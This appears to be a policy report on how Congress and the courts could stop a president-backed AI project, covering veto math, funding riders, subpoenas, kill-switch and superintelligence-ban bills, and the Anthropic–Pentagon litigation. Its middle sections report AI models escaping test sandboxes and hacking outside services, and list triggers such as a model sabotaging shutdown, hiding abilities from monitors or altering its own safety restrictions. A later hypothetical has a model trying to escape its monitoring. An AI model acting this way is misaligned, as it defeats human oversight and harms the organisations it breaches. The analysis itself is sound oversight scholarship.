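The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end a president's emergency without his consent. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the act to require a measure that the president can veto. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the measure. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress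 would face the same obstacle if it tried to end an emergency that a president had declared to control AI companies.

### How many Republicans would an override need?

Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

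| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Democrats, at least | 259 | 56 |
| Republicans needed | 31 | 11 |
| Share of all Republicans | more than 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |

These figures assume that no Democrat supports the president. For each one who does, an override needs another Republican vote. Absences make an override easier, because only the members who vote count. If 20 House Republicans stayed away, the threshold would fall to 277, and 18 Republican votes would be enough. Some Republicans might prefer staying away to voting against their own president.

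The bill would also have to pass both chambers first. A united Democratic majority could pass it in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans there would have to join the Democrats.

Congress rarely overrides a veto, but it can. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted to override because the bill also contained military pay and weapons programmes. Supporters of an AI halt would have better odds if they attached it to a bill like that than if they sent it to the president as a separate bill.

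The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns within that time and he does nothing, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. A bill that reached Trump in the last days of December 2026 could die this way, because the present Congress ends on 3 January. The next Congress would have to start again with a new bill.

### Cutting off the money

The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated by law, so a government project stops if Congress doesn't fund it. Congress can also add a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids agencies to use the money for a certain purpose. The president can't veto a rider without vetoing the whole bill, and vetoing a large spending bill may close much of the government.

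Congress used riders against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that began in 2002 to search records of purchases, travel and communications for signs of terrorist planning. In February 2003 Congress added a rider by Senator Ron Wyden to a spending law. The rider would cut off the programme's money unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days, and it restricted use of the system on Americans. That September Congress ended most of the funding and closed the office in charge.

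This only partly worked. The September law still allowed some of the tools for foreign intelligence work, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had moved to the NSA. An agency could continue an AI project under another name even more easily, since it can copy a model in hours and move its researchers to a different budget.

The Boland Amendments failed more seriously. Between 1982 and 1984 Congress passed several riders, named after Representative Edward Boland, to stop the Reagan administration from helping the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The strictest covered the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". White House officials decided that this wording did not cover the National Security Council's staff. Oliver North, a member of that staff, funded the Contras with money he raised from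 Saudi Arabia and private donors and with profits diverted from secret arms sales to Iran. The public learned of the scheme only in November 1986.

If Congress cut off an AI project's funding, the president could turn to private donors. AI companies already own chips and models, and one that wanted the president's goodwill might lend him both. Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting free services, but the executive branch's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether the arrangement was legal.

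Riders have little effect on a project that a company pays for itself, so Congress needs a law that regulates the company to stop one. OpenAI or Anthropic can train a model with money from customers and investors, which Congress can't withhold. Congress could forbid agencies to buy from a company that refused to stop training, but Anthropic survived the loss of its government business in 2026. Cutting the Commerce Department's AI budget would do even less, because it would remove the government's testers without restricting the labs.

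### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it

Congress can refuse money only for a project it can find in the budget. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members who voted for the money did not know what it was for. At first, officials drew on funds that the president and the Army could already spend. By February 1944 they needed more, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush met three House leaders, who agreed to get the money through without awkward questions. A few months later, officials made a similar arrangement with four senators. The Army placed the money under broad headings in its budget.

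Members of Congress who came across the Manhattan Project mostly agreed not to pursue it. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked about a huge plant near Pasco, Washington. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that it was part of a secret project, and Truman promised to ask no more. He got a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent, and in the spring of 1945 the Army let him and four colleagues tour the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

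Congress has better access today, but the law still allows some projects to be disclosed to only a few of its members. The Pentagon normally reports each year on its special access programmes to the committees that oversee defence. It can waive part of this duty for the most sensitive programmes and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Presidents may also limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

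These leaders may be unable to use what they learn. After a secret briefing on NSA surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not judge the programme properly because secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A leader briefed on a secret AI project would have the same difficulty. Few members could tell without expert help whether a failed safety test was a minor problem or a reason to stop the project.

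A private lab can fund a project outside the federal budget, so members of Congress might learn less about it than about a secret Pentagon programme, unless an insider told them or a committee demanded the records.

### Hearings, subpoenas and delay

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to a company as well as to an official. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and can summon Sam Altman, the commerce secretary or the head of the AI testing centre CAISI without Republican consent. Congress does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason for refusing, so a committee could subpoena test results that state law lets a company keep from the public.

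If a witness refuses, the chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt and ask federal prosecutors to bring charges. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. But prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over documents about a failed operation against gun smugglers, and the department declined to prosecute him. A president who wanted an AI project to continue could likewise have the department decline to prosecute a lab's chief executive whom Congress had held in contempt.

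The chamber can instead ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, but this is slow. The House's lawsuit over the Holder documents ended in a settlement in 2019, more than seven years after the subpoena. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, behind closed doors and after Trump had left office. A lab could train and replace several models during a delay that long. In theory, either chamber may also have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither has done so since 1935.

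Congress sometimes offers a witness immunity to get testimony faster, which can spoil a later prosecution. North and Poindexter testified about the Contra scheme in 1987 on the promise that prosecutors would not use their words against them. Juries convicted both men, but appeals judges overturned the verdicts because the televised testimony might have influenced other witnesses.

Most witnesses cooperate well before a contempt vote. Publicity can also achieve things a committee can't order. Public hearings might make customers, investors and staff uneasy about a dangerous model. Members can also reveal information that others would go to prison for revealing, as Senator Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers, because the Constitution protects their legislative work.

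In 1972 the Supreme Court extended this protection to an aide who had helped Gravel prepare his hearing, but not to Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers, because a book deal was not part of his work as a legislator. So a senator could read a secret AI test report aloud in committee but would take a legal risk by passing it to a newspaper. Her colleagues could still punish her, for example by removing her from the committee, and the immunity would not cover the employee who gave her the report.

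### The breach behind the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped the isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not yet released one of the two. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the test had prompted its models "to pursue advanced exploitation".

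OpenAI later acknowledged the system had also reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models left external test environments and got into real organisations' systems. Meta reported a similar case, which it blamed on a badly configured test.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the cyber agency CISA, would revise these definitions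 each year.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
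- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

None of these would count if they happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

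After an incident, the secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. She would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Under the bill, she would also consider writing rules for a graduated response. A company might begin by slowing a model down, giving it less computing power or disabling one ability. It could then suspend the model, shut it down, or move essential services to an older version.

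A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

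The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If she didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The request would not suspend the order, so the company might have to keep its model offline while it argued that the shutdown was a mistake. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

### Would the kill switch work against the president's wishes?

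The bill would let the secretary order a shutdown but would not require her to. If a model hid an ability from its monitors and the company reported this, a president who wanted the project to continue could tell the secretary to do nothing. If she ordered a shutdown anyway, he could dismiss her and have her successor withdraw the order. The officials she must consult also answer to him, as does the attorney general, who would sue a company that disobeyed the order.

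Congress might not hear about the incident. The secretary would have to report to Congress only after issuing an order, and the company's own report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A committee could still subpoena the company's report, but it would first have to suspect that the report existed.

The bill would thus give a president who wants to stop a model a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June, when it relied on export controls. If the president opposed a shutdown, companies would still have to build the equipment for one, and a later president could use it.

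It is uncertain whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. That is a natural reading, but the text is slightly broader. A company must have outside customers to be covered, but the bill defines the technology only by the cost of computing power. The government could therefore argue that an order to a company that sells one large model could also reach a second model that only its staff use. Neither reading would cover a lab that kept all its models private or a government laboratory with no commercial revenue.

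The exception for testing could matter more. OpenAI's models were in a test when they began to break out, so the company could say the breach was part of structured testing. The department could answer that the test ended when the models entered another company's computers, which nobody had set up as a controlled environment. The department would also have to show that the models had pursued an unintended goal or met another condition. That could be difficult, because OpenAI had told them to look for ways to break into systems. The bill might therefore not apply to the incident that prompted it.

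Another gap in the bill is that its listed actions cover running a model and giving people access to it, but not training a successor. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could try to forbid training as a proportionate measure, but the company would have a good argument that Congress intended something narrower.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also criticised the June export controls, doubts that officials could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks they are more likely to misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls government power to switch off a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require instead of competing on safety, and points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Reason adds that Congress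 considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it, partly because of fears about free speech.

The bill's wording gives some support to the worry about misuse, because three of its four triggers require no minimum amount of harm. If a coding model switched off a safety check to finish a task sooner, a secretary who disliked its maker could call this a loss of control. The proportionality requirement and the right to go to court would limit her, but only after the model was offline. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, supports the bill, calling it a "commonsense safeguard" in Roll Call. Neither he nor Thierer seems to have addressed whether a president might refuse to use the power.

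### Two other bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the commerce secretary the power to stop a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would write a prohibition into the law itself.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
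|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of homeland security | Commerce secretary | No order needed, because the statute forbids the work |
| What would stop | Running a model or giving access to it | Development, release or internal use | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development for a time |
| Trigger | An incident has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | The law takes effect |
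| Highest fine or prison term | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, 10 years | 20 years |

The FRONTIER Act closes several of the gaps in Lieu's bill. It explicitly covers internal use and development, so the secretary could halt a training run as well as a service offered to the public. An order would also normally cover new models trained largely on the outputs or weights of the forbidden one. The secretary could act before any damage occurred if she found a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does.

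She could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where she would have to produce the evidence. After that, she could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if she made a new finding each time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of work before a judge looked at the evidence.

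The bill also restricts the president. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on this ground would be unenforceable. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used an export-control letter to avoid making a written finding of such a risk. Officials might have argued that the bill did not apply because they were worried about foreign intelligence services.

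None of this would force a reluctant commerce secretary to act. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside inspector, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. A referral would make it harder for her to claim that nobody had warned her, but the decision would remain hers. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, which could protect a dangerous government project from an order.

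The Sanders and Casar bill depends much less on one official's goodwill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president who wanted companies to resume work lawfully would have to set up the regulator first, because leaving the department empty would prolong the pause.

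The permanent ban would apply to systems that exceed human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a company that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this means forcing the company to dissolve. A president could still pardon the people responsible or tell prosecutors to ignore violations. But the next president might prosecute anyone who hadn't been pardoned, and many banks, investors and engineers would hesitate to join a plainly illegal project.

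Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that companies are building systems they admit they do not fully understand. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to honour that promise. Some of the industry's staff support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

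Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban "a profound mistake" that would slow medical and scientific progress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would also outlaw any system with a single "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Sanders and Casar say that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the ban would cover models that labs already use. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

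This objection is strong if the bill is meant to prevent future superintelligence, but weaker against someone who wants to stop current development, which the bill would pause anyway. The bill's breadth does create a practical problem. An engineer might not know whether a modest improvement to a research tool had made it illegal, and the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations.

None of the three bills has come to a vote in either chamber. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before it adjourns. The bill was still in committee in late November, but House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which will help him push for it in January. Casar now favours a "skinny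 bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Overriding a veto would require the votes of at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

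## Could a court stop it?

Courts act only when somebody sues, and what a judge can do depends on what the plaintiff asks for. A plaintiff may ask the judge to restrain the executive, as the steel companies did when President Truman seized their mills, or to order an AI lab to stop training or using a model. Judges have restrained the executive in a dispute over AI, but no American court appears to have ordered a frontier lab to stop a training run.

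### What a plaintiff has to show

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing. They must show that the defendant has caused or is about to cause them a concrete injury, and that a court order would be likely to remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they expected the NSA to intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

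The plaintiff also needs a law that the defendant has broken. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside an agency's final decision if it exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or has no reasonable basis. The Act does not apply to private companies, so a suit against a lab has to rest on a contract, on the law of negligence or nuisance, or on a statute that private people can enforce. No federal statute forbids training a dangerous model, and California's SB 53 leaves enforcement of its safety rules to the state's attorney general.

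To get an injunction, the plaintiff must then show harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. If the plaintiff wants the injunction before trial, it must also show that it is likely to win. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on naval sonar exercises that could injure whales. The Supreme Court removed the two limits the Navy had challenged. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests.

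A lawsuit based on a general fear of AI catastrophe usually fails long before a judge weighs the hardships to each side. The closest precedent concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 two men sued the US government in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that one of them, Walter Wagner, had only a speculative fear of future harm, and that the US government did not control the machine.

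A plaintiff could bring better evidence against an AI lab, since OpenAI's models have already broken into other organisations' systems. But she would have to persuade the judge that the particular training run she was challenging was likely to harm her soon, and she would still need to identify a law that the lab was breaking.

Suing the government for failing to act would be no easier. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court ruled that judges normally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, unless Congress has limited the agency's choice. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary decide whether to order a shutdown, so a judge probably could not force her to.

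### How Anthropic's contract dispute reached two courts

The best evidence of how judges treat national-security claims about AI comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under a usage policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat this policy as a security risk, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

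That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. When Defense Secretary Hegseth set his deadline in February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was insecure.

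Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, publicly refused the terms on 26 February. On 27 February, about an hour after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop the company, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

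Anthropic had to fight the two designations in different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under § 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February before a trial judge in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

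Early rulings conflicted. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions while the case before her continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a military conflict.

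### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, so it does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. The government then dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do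 that, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but none of his six identical letters to committees discussed any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, did the assessment.

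Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once a plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin held that the government had not proved this. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say they were "very close here" to a deal. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it, because nobody had shown an emergency.

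Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued it. Trump was not a defendant, so the remedy applied to the agencies that carried out his directive. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement. But Lin refused to delay the injunction for even a week, because the government had been under her temporary order for five months without reporting any harm.

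### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under § 4713. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, in an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted "manipulate" neutrally, as roughly to arrange, operate or control. Under that interpretation, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

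Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". According to MeriTalk, he cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she examined involved a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

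The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude, the National Law Review reports. The majority held that notice after the designation was enough because the matter was urgent. The judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic got to respond later, but the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

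Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a supply-chain risk.

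The text supports both readings. Congress hardly needed to mention malicious changes separately if any deliberate change to a product is manipulation, which favours Henderson. But the same list also covers extracting data and doesn't mention motive there, which supports Katsas's reading.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. If the full court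 agreed to rehear the case, it would normally cancel the September opinion, as it did with the earlier opinion in a dispute over mass dismissals at the consumer finance agency (Mondaq, *Circuit Court Grants Union's Request For En Banc Rehearing*).

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
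| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What the ruling allows | Agencies can't enforce any of the three | The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

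The rulings are compatible on the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California ruling, because § 4713 does not require a bad motive.

The courts do disagree about why the government acted. The Washington case concerned a narrower order, while Lin was also reviewing Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute. A measure that goes far beyond the claimed danger is evidence of a wish to punish. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating with Anthropic after Amodei publicly criticised its position. Katsas thought it indicated that the company's speech had not caused the designation, while Lin thought it indicated that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

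*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a law professor's post on the blog Dorf on Law, helps explain the split. It argues that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, which supports the D.C. Circuit's approach. But it also treats Trump's "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's "corporate virtue-signaling" as near-admissions that speech was part of the motive. On the evidence Lin describes, her account of the motive is more convincing than Katsas's, which does little to explain those public attacks.

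The D.C. Circuit also deferred more to the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the court as saying it owed "more deference" on assessments of national security. A president who wanted an AI project to continue could ask for the same deference. Judges would probably be even more reluctant to take away a model the Pentagon says it needs in wartime than to tell it which supplier it may exclude.

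### When the evidence is a state secret

Under the state secrets privilege, the government can also withhold evidence that a plaintiff needs. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a military plane crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which the Air Force released decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

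To use the privilege, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, and may examine the evidence in private. If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it. The case can continue without it. But the judge must dismiss the case if the plaintiff can no longer prove her claim, if the defendant can't defend itself fairly, or if a trial would risk exposing the secret.

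The state secrets privilege can protect a private company too. Five men who said the CIA had sent them abroad to be tortured sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for arranging the flights. The government was not a defendant, but it joined the case and claimed the privilege. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit, six to five, before the company had answered the allegations. The government could also claim the privilege in a suit against an AI lab with a classified contract.

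A lab cannot itself claim the privilege. Its ordinary trade secrets get weaker protection, because a judge can let the other side's lawyers see them under a confidentiality order. In the San Francisco case, the government put its whole official record on the public docket. Lin cited this when she rejected secrecy as a reason for not warning Anthropic in advance.

### Who benefits from an injunction?

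In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that federal judges probably have no power to grant injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Several judges had issued nationwide injunctions against Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship.

If a president banned several AI companies from government work, each might have to sue separately. An injunction for Legion LegalTech, the company that challenged the June export controls, might have restored access only for its own Canadian developers. Plaintiffs can still sue as a class. Less than two weeks after the Supreme Court's *CASA* decision, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the birthright citizenship order again for a class of affected children. The Court also left open whether judges can cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

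*CASA* would matter much less in a suit to halt a training run. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour over loud music. The judge can help that person only by ordering the music turned down, which benefits the whole street. Likewise, a single plaintiff with a valid claim could get a training run stopped for everybody.

### A suit against a secret training run

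Suppose a lab starts a secret 100-day training run for a model the president wants. On day 20 a leak reveals that an earlier version tried to escape its monitoring software. The data centre's neighbours, an employee and a rival lab all go to court.

People living near a lab's data centre would probably fail if they sued over the danger of an AI escaping, because that harm is uncertain and they have no better claim than people who live far away. They would have a better case over fumes from gas turbines that the lab runs without a permit, because they breathe those fumes and the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue. But the judge would order the lab to fix or switch off the turbines, and the lab could continue training with power from the grid or in another data centre.

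State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Some can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they generally require strong proof that the harm is coming. A lab working for the government might be able to move such a case to federal court.

If the lab fired the employee for objecting, she would have a concrete injury and perhaps a whistleblower claim. A judge could restore her job and pay. Halting the run would not repair that injury, so she would need some other law that entitled her to a halt. If she had lost a security clearance, *Egan* would make even the claim over her firing harder to win.

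The rival would have the best chance if it could show that a former employee had taken its training method to the lab. Federal trade secrets law allows a judge to forbid the use of a stolen method, and the lab might be unable to continue the run without it. But judges usually keep such orders narrow. In 2017 Waymo accused Uber of using stolen files on self-driving cars. The judge ordered Uber to return the files and not to let the engineer who had taken them do the relevant work, but let Uber's programme continue. Waymo settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million. The rival could also settle, and the run would then resume even if it was dangerous.

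All of them would face limits on time and money. A federal judge can grant a temporary order for 14 days and normally extend it once. The plaintiff usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If idle chips cost the lab $4 million a day, its losses over 14 days would be $56 million. A rival might be able to afford a bond that size, but the neighbours would need the judge to reduce or waive it.

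Anthropic waited 17 days for its preliminary injunction and 171 days for Lin's final ruling. At that pace, plaintiffs who sued on day 20 would get a preliminary decision on day 37 and a final one on day 191, three months after the run ended. They would therefore have to win a preliminary injunction and keep it while the lab appealed.

If the run were part of a classified Pentagon contract, the defence secretary could claim the state secrets privilege over the logs and the contract. The neighbours might also be unable to demand an environmental review. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a peace group wanted the Navy to study the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a site on Oahu. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide whether the Navy had to do the study, because it was secret whether the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons there. If the government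 had authorised the work, federal law would generally limit the rival's patent or copyright claim to money from the government.

If one of the plaintiffs nevertheless won and the lab kept training on the president's orders, the judge could fine the lab every day until it obeyed. The president can pardon criminal contempt of court, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017, but a pardon is generally thought not to cancel fines meant to force obedience.

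## Could states, watchdog agencies, foreign governments or the company stop it?

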